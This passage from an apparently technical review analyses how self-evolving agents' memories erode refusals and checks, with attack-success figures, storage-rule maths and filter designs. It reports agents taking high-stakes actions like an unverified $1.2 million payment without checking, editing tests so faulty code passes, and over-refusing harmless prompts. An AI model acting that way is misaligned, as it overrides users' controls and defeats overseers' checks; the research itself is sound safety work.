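On BrowserART, GPT-4o's ASR was 37% without lessons, 51% with them, and 38% with instructions padded to be longer. With padding, the other four models' ASR on BrowserART stayed within three points of its baseline. On both BrowserART and SafeAgentBench, every model did more harm with lessons than with padding. Length is therefore not the main cause of the increased harm in these agents. The result also makes length a less likely explanation for SE-Agent's lost refusals, although SE-Agent used a different model and prompt.

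The household agent's padding repeated that the agent would carry out a plan to fulfil the goal, and that it could try even if some necessary items were missing. This general encouragement to act hardly raised the ASR, so the lessons must have had a more specific effect.

The cause of the extra harm remains unclear because the comparison changed several things at once. ReasoningBank introduces its lessons with a note that they come from the agent's own past and may help. Its prompt also instructs the model to discuss whether to use each one "and then take action". The comparison removed this introduction along with the lessons. The extra harm could come from the advice in the lessons, from the suggestion that the agent has done such things before, or from the instruction to act. Keeping the introduction but following it with lessons from an unrelated field, such as chess, would help separate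 these explanations.

### What the attribution analysis adds

Zhao and colleagues also examined the inner workings of three of the smaller models, Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B, to see which parts of the prompt influenced the output. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which assign a weight to each earlier word. The weight determines how much information passes from that word to the one the model is processing. The researchers multiplied each weight by how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's prediction error on the output. They then averaged the results separately for the system instructions, the retrieved lessons and the task.

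The lessons scored high throughout the network. When padding in the form of longer instructions replaced them, the score for that text fell sharply in the deeper layers. This is good evidence that the models use the lessons and largely ignore the padding.

This analysis doesn't show that the lessons caused the unsafe behaviour. A memory that works well should influence the output, and the lessons would probably score just as high when the agent was doing something safe, such as watering the plants. The prompt also instructs the model to discuss each lesson before acting, which means much of the output is about the lessons. A more informative analysis would compare tasks where the lessons turned a safe answer into an unsafe one with tasks where they made no difference. The best causal evidence in the paper is the length control, because it changed the prompt and measured what the agents did.

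### How much of the rise is lost refusals

As with the charity's mailing tool, a higher ASR can come from greater ability rather than fewer refusals. Ability seems to affect the household results a great deal. Without a memory, Qwen3-8B carried out 15.6% of the hazardous instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 30.1%. On BrowserART the order was reversed, with Qwen3-8B at 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 17%. Since Qwen3-8B, a small model, complied with most harmful requests in a browser, it is unlikely to be the most cautious of the seven models in a household. It probably failed at many household tasks that it was willing to attempt.

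As a partial check, Zhao and colleagues hired three annotators to examine the tasks where an agent behaved safely without lessons but unsafely with them, and to choose one main cause for each.

The annotators chose "sensitive execution" when a lesson was harmless in general but dangerous in the situation. In one example, an agent was told to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. It did both, citing a retrieved lesson that recommended finding and activating key components such as lighting. "Standard execution" covered general advice about getting things done. An agent told to open a cabinet and break a window cited a lesson on following steps in sequence, then planned to do both.

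The remaining label, "format recovery", covered cases where the lessons mainly helped the agent write its plan in a usable form. The agent had previously failed for a technical reason, so these changes were not lost refusals. The label accounted for up to 17% of the changes on BrowserART, depending on the model, and for 18% to 39% on SafeAgentBench.

Comparing these shares with the overall results gives a rough idea of how much they matter. GPT-4o's three percentages on BrowserART, for example, fit 20 tasks that turned unsafe, one of them because of format. Its ASR rose by only 14 tasks, so another six must have turned safe. The same reconstruction works for all five models in the length test, if the annotators labelled every change from the same runs. These are the totals:

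| | Turned unsafe | Of these, format recovery | Turned safe | Net rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 88 | 6 | 27 | 61 |
| SafeAgentBench | 183 | 54 | 95 | 88 |

Format recovery is far too rare on BrowserART to explain the rise in ASR, but it could explain more than half of the rise on SafeAgentBench. The true share may be lower, because some of the 95 tasks that turned safe may have done so when lessons broke a working format. Even so, the SafeAgentBench results are much weaker evidence of lost refusals than they appear in the table of ASRs.

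Chance also explains some of the changes. The annotators had no label for chance, so they had to attribute every change to the lessons. These runs used a temperature of 0.7, high enough for an agent to accept a request on one attempt and decline it on the next. On SafeAgentBench, 95 tasks changed from unsafe to safe, which suggests that many of the 183 changes from safe to unsafe could have happened without any lessons.

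A single model's result is weaker evidence still. By the same reconstruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 11 BrowserART tasks turn unsafe and six turn safe. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. The combined results for all five models are much stronger evidence, with 88 changes to unsafe and 27 to safe, although the models faced the same 100 tasks, so these changes may not be independent.

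GPT-4o judged all of these results, and it could have exaggerated the effect of memory. Agents with lessons begin by discussing them and then set out a plan, so the effect would be inflated if the judge is more likely to rate a long, orderly plan as harmful. General strictness or leniency would matter less, because it would affect both conditions and much of the error would cancel. Zhao and colleagues report that the judge's verdicts agree well with human ones, which makes a large bias towards seeing harm in such plans less likely. People could test for it by rating answers with and without lessons, without knowing which is which.

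Even on BrowserART, an agent that became unsafe on a task hadn't necessarily refused it before. It may have chosen a safe alternative, which the researchers also counted as safe behaviour, or tried the task without lessons and got stuck. Shao and colleagues counted refusals directly but didn't control for length. Zhao and colleagues controlled for length but reported the attack success rate (ASR) instead of refusals. Together, the two studies make a good case that harmless experience can erode refusals in coding and browser agents, but the question is still open for household agents.

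### Newer agents and models

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* appeared in a conference volume in July 2026, but all seven of its models date from 2025 or earlier. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), cites that paper's finding only for the web and household settings that Zhao and colleagues tested. Chen, Feng and colleagues also call for evaluations that follow an agent over time, because one-off scores can't show whether the cause of a failure is still in the agent's memory.

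Later experiments point the same way, though they measure other things. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that modify themselves through experience with agents that don't, using three base models. The self-modifying agents had 1,105 safety failures and the others had 833, with 3,435 attempts in each group. In 514 test cases only the self-modifying agent failed, and in 242 only the other one did, so experience prevented some failures but caused about twice as many. The benchmark counts all kinds of safety failures, so some of the difference may be unrelated to refusals.

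*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) covers agents that write reusable skills from past tasks. Harm on malicious tasks rose in 17 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, while performance on harmless tasks improved in 15. All 21 used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and the agents met malicious tasks while they were learning, so the study doesn't test the effect of harmless experience alone. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, but retrieved them in only 19 and did harm in a new session in only 15, so writing an unsafe skill doesn't always lead to harm.

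The pattern is different again when memory contains misleading material from the start. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), the attack success rate was already about 76% in the first round and did not clearly rise over the next two rounds unless users gave biased feedback.

*The Memory Trap* covers the most recent models, Claude versions up to Fable 5. In one experiment, a user tells the agent during a minor coding chore that it doesn't need to keep asking for confirmation, and the agent writes itself a note. In a later session, the agent faces a high-stakes task, such as changing a payment, where it should check something first. Without a note, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost never acted without checking. With one, they did so in 35% to 81% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of task.

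Those requests came from ordinary users with legitimate aims, so the agents had nothing to refuse, but they did lose the habit of stopping to check. Checking and refusing are closely related, and the charity would care about both, but a model could easily lose one and keep the other.

Another experiment in the same paper tested whether stronger models resist the problem. The agents first spent ten sessions legitimately updating outdated software tests. They then faced programming tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification, so they could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. Notes from the earlier work raised Sonnet 4.6's cheating rate by 4 percentage points, Sonnet 5's by 16 and Opus 4.7's by 19. Opus 4.8's rate rose from 29% to 74%. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

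## Choosing which episodes to store

The agents that refused less often after purely harmless work had memories full of advice on carrying out tasks and nothing about declining them. A memory can become this skewed because the agent never receives a request it should decline, or because it correctly declines harmful requests but its memory stores only completed tasks. Developers can decide what the memory stores, even though they can't control which requests arrive.

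### How current systems score a correct refusal

Agent Workflow Memory (Wang et al.) stores only attempts that its judge labels successful. Refusing the fraudulent bank mailing doesn't fulfill the request, so the refusal presumably wouldn't be stored. A more lenient judge wouldn't help much, because a workflow is a series of actions and an immediate refusal contains only one, the command to stop.

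ReasoningBank, Ouyang and colleagues' system, would probably label the refusal a failure and draw a lesson from it. The lesson could be that the agent shouldn't give up on mailings so early, and storing that would be worse than storing nothing.

Memento would store the refusal, but with a reward of 0. Zhou and colleagues measure success by comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer. A refusal doesn't match any reference answer, so it would get the same reward as a failed attempt.

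The version of Memento with a trained retriever could make this worse. It learns to predict Q, the probability that a given case will lead to success on a given task, by minimising

L = −r log Q − (1 − r) log(1 − Q),

where r is the reward. Suppose a refusal case leads the agent to decline a fraudulent mailing. The reward is 0, so training lowers Q for that case on similar requests. If a newsletter case leads the agent to send the mailing instead, the reward is 1 and Q rises. The retriever would learn to favour execution cases on exactly the requests that the agent should decline.

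None of the three papers tested harmful requests, so these are consequences of their scoring rules, not results that anyone has observed.

### What a completion filter leaves behind

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, write the usual storage rule as

M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {(q, s) : r > δ},

where q is the request, s is the strategy the agent used, r is its score for completing the task and δ is the pass mark. The rule sets a minimum for success and none for safety. They argue that a memory built this way can fill up with shortcuts that score well but are unsafe. In one of their examples, a model without memory declined to explain how to harass someone anonymously online. With memory, it listed seven techniques and added a disclaimer.

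A memory can be skewed without any unsafe shortcuts, though. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful. It refuses 190 of the harmful requests and carries out the other ten, along with every harmless request. A completion filter stores the 9,810 completed cases and none of the 190 refusals. The agent refused 95% of the harmful requests, but the only ones in its memory are the ten it carried out.

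Storing the 190 refusals only partly solves the problem, because the model reads just the few cases that the retriever picks. Say that 3 refusal cases and 30 harmless lookalikes are equally similar to a new harmful request, and the retriever picks three of these 33 at random. The probability that it picks no refusal is

(30/33) × (29/32) × (28/31) ≈ 0.74.

In the earlier bank mailing example, the refusal rate was 95% with a refusal case and 70% with a newsletter case. If one refusal among the three retrieved cases has the full effect, storing refusals raises the overall rate from 70% to only about 76.5%.

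With the same 30 lookalikes, the memory would need eight refusal cases to bring the chance of missing every refusal below one half. Storing fewer of the lookalike newsletters works better. With three refusal cases and only five lookalikes, the chance falls to 18%. In practice, similarity scores are rarely tied. A refusal about one bank should rank near the top for a request about another, but it may rank much lower for a request for a mailing that impersonates a tax office or a delivery company.

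### What happens when agents store refusals

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* tested whether refusals in memory protect an agent. The researchers used ReasoningBank with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They added 50 harmful tasks from Agent-SafetyBench (for web agents) and SafeAgentBench (for household agents) to the agents' harmless ones, and left those 50 out of the later tests. They controlled by hand whether the memory recorded only successful executions of the harmful tasks, only refusals, or both.

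When the memory stored only executions, the attack success rate (ASR) kept rising. In the household tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B ended with a higher ASR than with harmless experience alone. Storing refusals prevented much of the rise, even when the memory also contained harmful executions. This is encouraging because an agent in real use will sometimes carry out a harmful request and store the result.

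Stored refusals protected agents but also led them to complete fewer harmless tasks. In the household tests, memories containing only refusals gave the lowest ASR but reduced success on harmless tasks. Mixed memories fell in between on both measures.

The paper plots these results as curves but gives no numbers, so it is hard to compare the protection gained with the harmless work lost. The proportion of harmful tasks was also unusually high. Elsewhere in the paper, the agents learned from 106 harmless web tasks or 269 harmless household tasks. If the researchers used the same tasks here, the 50 harmful ones made up about a third of the web tasks and a sixth of the household tasks. In the example with 10,000 requests, harmful requests make up 2%. An agent with so few refusals would probably gain less protection and lose less harmless work.

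The researchers also inferred over-refusal from the drop in task success, without counting refusals. But an agent can fail a harmless task without refusing it. For example, if two of the three lessons it retrieves are about refusals, only one is left to help with the task.

### How much harmless work stored refusals cost

In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), models gave fewer unsafe responses when they had a memory of safety lessons. Several models debate how to respond to a harmful prompt. If any response is unsafe, another model writes a lesson about what went wrong, and the system stores it. On later prompts, the models see the five most similar lessons. In debates where an extra model asked probing questions, the lessons reduced unsafe responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, from 21.0% to 15.2% in one group of three models and from 28.9% to 6.4% in another group.

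The researchers measured over-refusal with XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The table shows how often the first group of models answered the harmless prompts without refusing.

| Model | No memory | Written lessons | Hybrid memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 73.6% | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama | 82.4% | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| Phi | 80.8% | 80.8% | 72.8% |

The hybrid memory, which combines written lessons with fine-tuning, made Mistral and Phi refuse many more harmless prompts. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the relevant comparison for an agent whose weights stay fixed is the written lessons alone, which had almost no effect.

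However, something besides memory seems to have affected the XSTest results. Another version of the system turns lessons into rules that reject matching prompts before the model sees them. With these rules, Mistral answered 7.0 percentage points more of the harmless prompts and Llama 8.8 points more. The rules can only reject prompts, so some other difference between the runs must have raised the scores. Differences that large could hide a real drop of a few points.

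The models with written lessons refused at most 1.8% of 1,000 ordinary trivia questions, but accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.2% for Mistral and from 57.9% to 52.3% for Phi. Llama's accuracy rose slightly. Refusals account for less than half of each drop. Safety lessons may therefore make a model worse at harmless tasks without making it refuse them, and the same could have happened to the agents that stored refusals.

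A preliminary study of robots also reports little loss of usefulness. *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An) describes a system that stores commands that led to safety violations and turns recurring patterns into general constraints. The system then blocks similar commands before the robot acts on them. It reached a safety rate of 94%, against 52% for the baseline, with 97% task success. If the 97% refers to harmless commands, the system wrongly blocked at most 3% of them. Harmless commands that closely resemble past violations would be a harder test.

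Both of these systems keep safety lessons apart from ordinary work experience. RedDebate's memory contains nothing else, and the robot's memory works as a filter. In ReasoningBank, refusals and procedures share one memory and the same few places in the prompt, so a refusal can displace a procedure. This could explain why storing refusals interfered more with harmless work there, but nobody has compared the designs using the same agent. Until someone does, developers of agents with a shared memory should expect stored refusals to interfere with some harmless work.

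### What a refusal case should contain

A system that stores refusals needs a third outcome, "declined", alongside success and failure. Someone also has to check that each refusal was right, since the agent would learn from a mistaken one to turn down legitimate work.

A stored refusal should include the reason for it. If the case records only that the agent declined a mailing, the model can't tell how that mailing differed from a newsletter. A more useful case would record that the user asked to send a message in a bank's name, that nothing showed the bank had agreed, and that the message asked for account details. It could also include a note that a joint invitation with the bank's written approval would be fine.

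Distillation can easily remove these details. When Cheng and colleagues have a model extract lessons from failed attempts, they prompt it to leave out specific entities and focus on general patterns. For the bank mailing, this could produce a lesson such as "be careful with bulk email", which would make the agent hesitate over every newsletter.

The agent may also ignore a distilled lesson. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the experience given to agents and checked whether their decisions changed. Across four memory systems, 13 models and nine environments, agents consistently relied on raw experience but often disregarded or misread condensed experience, even when it was the only experience they had.

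This can be reconciled with the finding that ReasoningBank's condensed lessons made agents more harmful. A lesson about breaking tasks into steps can make an agent more inclined to act even if it applies the lesson badly, but to use a refusal lesson, the agent has to recognise which requests it applies to.

That is a reason to store the full exchange with the explanation, at least until tests show that a shorter version works as well. Short lessons do sometimes work, though. When Asad and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B lessons learned from HarmBench, its rate of unsafe responses fell from 41.5% to 6.5% on WildJailbreak, a different set of harmful prompts that includes disguised ones.

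Another option is to pair each refusal case with a similar harmless request that the agent carried out. The charity could store the refused bank mailing alongside a newsletter that warned members about fake bank emails. Seeing both would help the model identify what made the mailing harmful, which should reduce over-refusal.

Pairing barely makes refusals easier to retrieve. If each of the 3 refusal cases in the earlier example is stored together with one of the 30 lookalikes, the retriever chooses from 3 pairs and 27 single cases. It still retrieves no refusals 72% of the time. None of these studies tested pairing. The mixed memories in the household experiment aren't a test of it because they combined refusals with executions of harmful tasks.

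A new memory has no refusal cases. If only one request in a thousand is fraudulent, the charity's agent could work for months before storing one. The web and household agents lost much of their safety early on, so it would make sense to write a few pairs by hand and load them before the agent starts work.

### Adding cases by coverage

Case-based reasoning offers a way to avoid storing forty newsletters. A case's coverage is the set of problems the system can solve with it. In *Remembering to Add*, Zhu and Yang (1999) build a case base by adding cases according to their coverage, and prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best possible case base. If each step adds the case that covers the most new problems, a standard mathematical result guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage achievable with the same number of cases.

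The method would store the first newsletter case, which covers many new requests, and skip the next 39 because they add almost nothing. A refusal case for the bank mailing adds coverage only if declining counts as a solution. If a solution must complete the task, the refusal case covers nothing. Worse, the newsletter case then appears to cover the bank mailing too, because following its steps would send the mailing.

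Weighting problems by frequency would bring the skew back. Suppose the 9,800 harmless requests in the earlier example fall into 20 kinds of 490 each, and the 200 harmful ones fall into ten kinds of 20 each. If each case covers one kind and the memory has room for 20 cases, the harmless kinds fill it, and the memory covers 98% of all requests but none of the harmful ones. A harmful request would need about 25 times the weight of a harmless one to compete for a place. The developer has to choose that weight, because the frequency of requests doesn't measure how much harm each could do.

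### Scoring cases for trustworthiness

In TAME, the system that Cheng and colleagues propose, each case has a usefulness score, Q, which starts at 0.5, and a short trustworthiness note about any concerns over truthfulness, robustness, safety, privacy or fairness. The retriever finds cases above a similarity threshold and selects those with the highest Q. The model then reads each selected case with its note.

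After the task, an evaluator model estimates how much each case contributed to the outcome, as a number c between 0 and 1. The system then updates the usefulness score:

new Q = Q + 0.2 × c × (r − Q),

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The trust notes don't affect which cases the retriever selects, so TAME could make skew worse. A newsletter case's score rises from 0.5 to about 0.95 after it contributes fully to ten successes, while a new refusal case starts at 0.5. If all 30 lookalikes have built up high scores, the retriever will pick three of them every time, and the chance of missing every refusal case will rise from 74% to 100%. If the system also counts a correct refusal as a failure, a refusal case's score will drop to 0.4 the first time it contributes fully to one.

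The note on a newsletter case could still help if it included an instruction to check who has the right to use the sender's name. But the evaluator's instructions are to judge whether the experience itself is accurate, coherent and harmless. A newsletter procedure meets all three criteria, even though it becomes dangerous when combined with a fraudulent request.

Cheng and colleagues tested TAME with memories built from ordinary problems in science, mathematics, programming and tool use. With GPT-5.2 on tool use, ReasoningBank's overall trustworthiness score fell from 75.8% to 58.1% as its memory grew, while TAME's fell from 76.2% to 72.8%. Much of this difference came from privacy, where ReasoningBank's score fell from 88.8% to 49.0%. On safety, the category closest to refusals, TAME's score fell more than ReasoningBank's, from 76% to 70% compared with 74% to 71%.

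The pattern is similar across both models and all four subjects. Safety fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points with ReasoningBank and 1.0 with TAME. TAME finished with the higher safety score in six of the eight comparisons, but it was already ahead in seven of them before either system had stored anything, so its higher scores may be due more to its prompts than to its memory.

Removing the trust notes made little difference either. In the science tests with GPT-5.2, after the first set of problems, overall trustworthiness was 80.9% with the notes and 80.2% without them. After the second set, the two scores were the same.

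The usefulness scores may be more valuable for performance. With GPT-5.2, TAME solved 73.3% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 58.7% for the best competing system. A trust score could protect refusals only if it influenced which cases the system stores or retrieves.

### How far skew explains the drift

A completion filter can't have caused the loss of safety in the experiments with harmless tasks. Those agents received no harmful requests while building their memories, so there were no refusals for a filter to discard. But in real use, a filter can keep an agent's memory skewed toward compliance no matter how many harmful requests the agent declines.

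Stored refusals held back the rise in ASR, which is the best evidence that skew matters. But each stored refusal also reminds the model about safety, and this reminder, rather than the reduced skew, may explain the effect. If so, a sentence in the system prompt might work as well, even though it would leave the memory as skewed as before. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare stored refusals with general safety reminders of the same length, keeping the number of retrieved items constant. They could then vary the share of refusals to see whether the refusal rate changes with it.

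Skew also can't explain all the differences between agents. On BrowserART, memory raised GPT-4o's ASR about twice as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, although both memories came entirely from harmless tasks. The harm also grew with the number of lessons retrieved at once, so the amount of them matters as well as the balance. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, ReasoningBank's safety scores barely fell on average, although its memories also came from harmless problems.

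Skew probably contributes to the loss of refusals, but it doesn't reliably predict the size of the loss. An agent with no refusal cases in its memory may have lost one refusal in a hundred or one in four, and a developer can find out which only by testing the agent with harmful requests.

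## Keeping wrong and overbroad lessons out of memory

A memory with plenty of refusals can still contain bad lessons. A judge may have marked a failed run as a success, or a model may have condensed a good run into a rule that covers too much. Case-based reasoning has filters for such noise, but they can also delete refusals that should stay in memory.

### How agents copy their own mistakes

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans the path of a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output. For the health-records agent, they measured the similarity between outputs with a code plagiarism detector.

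Resemblance doesn't prove copying, because similar questions often have similar right answers. Changing what the agent retrieves gives better evidence. When the researchers replaced the driving agent's own stored paths with correct ones, it immediately did better, and its lead over the unaltered version grew when the agent stored every run. In another test, adding random errors to a fixed memory made the agent's success rate drop quickly within 500 tasks.

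Errors can persist when an agent copies its past outputs. The agent stores a wrong output, retrieves it for a similar task, repeats the error and stores the result as another case. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

A simplified model shows how much damage it can do. Suppose the agent copies a retrieved case, right or wrong, in a share c of tasks. In the rest it works out the answer itself and gets it wrong with probability e. If a share w of the memory is wrong, the error rate on new tasks is

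E = c·w + (1 − c)·e.

Suppose an agent copies a retrieved case on 60% of tasks (c = 0.6) and gets 40% of the other tasks wrong (e = 0.4). If its memory starts out free of errors, it gets 16% of its first tasks wrong. If it stores every run, the share of wrong cases in memory (w) rises until it equals the agent's error rate (E), which happens only when both reach 40%. By then the agent does no better than it would without copying, so it has lost the benefit of its correct starting cases. A filter that accepts 90% of right runs and 30% of wrong ones would hold the error rate at about 21%.

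### What a filter achieves

Xiong and colleagues compared four storage rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right, not its refusal rate.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (fixed memory) | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a model accepts | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that match the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

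The model filter for health records was very crude, storing a run whenever the agent signalled that it had finished the task. Even so, accuracy was more than twice as high as when every run was stored. At least 1,000 of the 1,781 stored answers must still have been wrong, because the agent answered only about 750 of the 2,392 tasks correctly.

For the driving agent, a model judged whether each path headed towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. The agent did worse with this filter than with a fixed memory. The starting cases all contained correct paths, so adding cases through even a moderately good filter could make the memory worse on average. The network agent's scores differ so little that, with 1,200 test cases, chance could explain much of the gap.

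The filter that checks against the true answer worked best for all three agents, but an agent in real use rarely has the true answer. The filter also wouldn't solve the charity's problem, because all forty newsletters went out correctly and would pass.

### Two classical noise filters

Wilson's 1972 editing rule compares each stored case with the three most similar others and deletes the case if most of them have a different label. Wilson made the rule for classifiers that label a new item by a vote among the most similar known items. Cunningham and Delany describe a later version that repeats the process until no more cases qualify for deletion.

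*An Analysis of Case-Base Editing in a Spam Filtering System* (Delany and Cunningham, 2004) uses a method called blame-based noise reduction, which deletes cases that cause errors when the system retrieves them. For example, if a legitimate email is mislabelled as spam and leads the filter to block other legitimate emails, the method deletes the mislabelled email. This differs from Wilson's rule, which deletes a case for being outvoted rather than for helping to outvote a correct one.

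*Blame-Based Noise Reduction* (Pasquier, Delany and Cunningham, 2005) compared the two approaches on many datasets. Blaming cases for errors generally worked better than the repeated version of Wilson's rule. But when the researchers added noise artificially, they found both methods "far from perfect" at removing it.

### Why a refusal looks like noise

A developer could apply Wilson's rule to an agent's memory by labelling each case "declined" or "carried out". Suppose the charity's memory holds forty newsletters and one refused bank mailing. The refusal's three nearest neighbours are all newsletters labelled "carried out", so the rule deletes the refusal.

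Adding a few more refusals may not help. Consider again a memory with 3 refusals and 30 harmless lookalikes, all equally similar. A refusal survives only if both of the other refusals are among its three nearest neighbours. Only 30 of the 4,960 ways to pick three neighbours from the other 32 cases include both, so each refusal has a 0.6% chance of surviving. With eight refusals, that chance rises to about 9%. The memory would need 31 refusals to give each one a 50% chance.

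Refusals of similar requests will tend to cluster. If the agent has declined three almost identical bank scams, each will probably have the other two among its three nearest neighbours, so all three will stay in memory. A developer who first removed near-copies would remove this protection. Pairing each refusal with a similar harmless request also puts the refusal at risk, because it adds a close neighbour with the other label.

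Losing exceptions can also hurt ordinary performance. In *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel tested this on four language tasks, including the pronunciation of written words. Accuracy tended to fall when they deleted atypical cases or cases that were poor predictors of other cases' labels. Their explanation is that valid exceptions in language often occur in small groups, which are hard to tell apart from errors. Harmful requests may form similar small groups, such as a few bank scams or a few fake tax notices.

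*Improving Identification of Difficult Small Classes by Balancing Class Distribution* (Laurikkala, 2001) adapts Wilson's rule to protect rare cases, such as the rare diagnoses in the medical data it mainly uses. This variant keeps every case of the chosen small class and applies Wilson's rule only to the others. It also deletes neighbours that outvote a small-class case. Across ten datasets, this cleaning raised the share of small-class cases that a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly identified from 39% to 62%, but lowered its overall accuracy from 76% to 71%.

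For an agent, refusals would be the small class, and some of the lost accuracy would probably be over-refusal. Keeping the small class and thinning the larger ones at random worked just as well for the rare cases, at 63%. This suggests the charity could get much of the benefit without a sophisticated filter, by keeping its refusals and storing fewer newsletters. But this would also keep any mistaken refusals, so someone would need to check each refusal before the agent stored it.

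Blame-based noise reduction is more likely to keep a lone refusal. In a vote among three cases, one refusal can't outvote two newsletters, so it causes no errors and stays in memory. The method instead blames the newsletters that outvote it.

That advantage can disappear if cases are blamed according to the results of the agent's real tasks. In the 2026 version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues point out that evaluating later tasks provides quality labels for the cases those tasks used, without separate labeling. But a judge that scores only task completion would mark down a refusal case each time it prevented a fraud, much as Memento's trained retriever would.

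Even a judge that recognises fraud may not be enough. Suppose the agent retrieves one newsletter case for 200 requests, and the case contributes to one fraudulent mailing, an error rate of 0.5%. The agent retrieves a refusal case for ten requests, and that case leads it to decline four legitimate joint invitations, an error rate of 40%. A filter based on error rates would delete the refusal case. It would rate the newsletter case as worse only if it counted one fraud as more than 80 mistaken refusals. Deleting the newsletter case would achieve little, because the agent would retrieve another newsletter case instead.

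### When a lesson covers too much

Neither filter is designed for a lesson that was right when the agent learned it but is wrong elsewhere. The notes in *The Memory Trap* with instructions for agents to stop asking for confirmation are examples.

One note recorded that the user wanted the agent to "just proceed" without asking before it took actions. In a later session, Sonnet 4.6 received a request to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It questioned the account in all ten runs without the note, but applied the configuration in every run with it.

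Across the paper's sets of high-stakes tasks, such notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and to 35–58% for Opus 4.7. In some of these tasks no user was available, but the agent could have found the problem by running an optional check. The notes made it skip that check too, although the user had only asked it to stop interrupting.

The paper distinguishes two ways this failure can happen. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the original exchange H justifies the lesson, and sc(m) the situations the stored memory m covers as written.

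- Overbroad writing means that sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). "Don't ask before deleting this file" becomes "don't ask before acting".
- Overbroad use means that the agent applies the lesson outside sc(m). A note says not to ask before deleting scratch files, and the agent takes this as permission to change a payment.

A raw transcript records the exchange itself, so the only error it can lead to is being applied too broadly. Comparing notes with transcripts therefore gives some idea of how much harm comes from condensing transcripts into notes. The table shows the percentage of attempts at high-stakes coding tasks in which each model acted without asking the user.

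| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6 | 33 | 81 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.4 | 11 | 49 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.5 | 9 | 38 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 14 | 15 |
| Fable 5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 5 |

For Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, notes did far more harm than transcripts, so storing full transcripts would have prevented much of the harm, though not all of it. Opus 4.8 did about equally badly with either, and Fable 5 was hardly affected. But on tasks where the agent had to apply a batch of reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either form of memory.

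Condensing did even more damage in an experiment with software tests. The notes came from the ten sessions of updating outdated tests and often advised changing the test whenever it disagreed with the code. The researchers gave the agents 50 cases where the test was correct and the code was faulty, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown role. In 82% of attempts with notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without memory and under 1% with transcripts.

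Lessons in caution can also be applied too broadly. Some users described how overly kind feedback had harmed them and asked for stricter criticism. When given notes from these conversations, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without the notes.

The researchers scripted all these conversations and deliberately chose later tasks outside the lesson's proper scope, so the rates don't show how often such failures happen in real use. The researchers also loaded each note automatically. A real retriever might not pick a note about deleting files when the agent is about to make a payment, but it would readily pick a note about a newsletter when the agent is working on the bank mailing.

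### Why reading the notes isn't enough

A developer could try to catch overbroad notes by having a person or a model read them. In *The Memory Trap*, a model rated 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. It rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by two levels on average.

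But the ratings didn't reliably predict harm. Notes in the three narrowest levels led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 phrased only 15% of its notes as standing rules, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes still made it less safe.

The wording seems to matter for at least one model. When the memory file already contained a long profile of the user's hobbies, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from about 80% to 53%. The standing rules it still wrote were as harmful as before. A note that covers only one kind of action can still be a standing rule, which may be why ratings of breadth missed the danger.

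A better check would be to give the agent the new note, test the agent on a few tasks outside the note's proper scope, and store the note only if the agent still behaves safely. If a note causes unsafe actions 35% of the time, the chance that ten independent probes all miss it is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%. If it causes them only 5% of the time, as with Fable 5, the chance is about 60%. A few probes could therefore catch the worst notes, but wouldn't reliably catch a small loss of refusals. *The Memory Trap* recommends judging remedies by the agent's behaviour, but doesn't test this kind of filter.

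### Memory that is contaminated from the start

*MemEvoBench* fills an agent's memory with both correct and misleading entries. Many of the misleading ones are mostly accurate but leave out a warning, such as a story about coffee relieving a headache that doesn't mention when coffee is unsafe. The benchmark has 108 requests for advice and 83 tasks that use tools. Each test has three rounds, and the agent stores its response after each one. In some runs, simulated users also praise risky shortcuts and criticise cautious answers.

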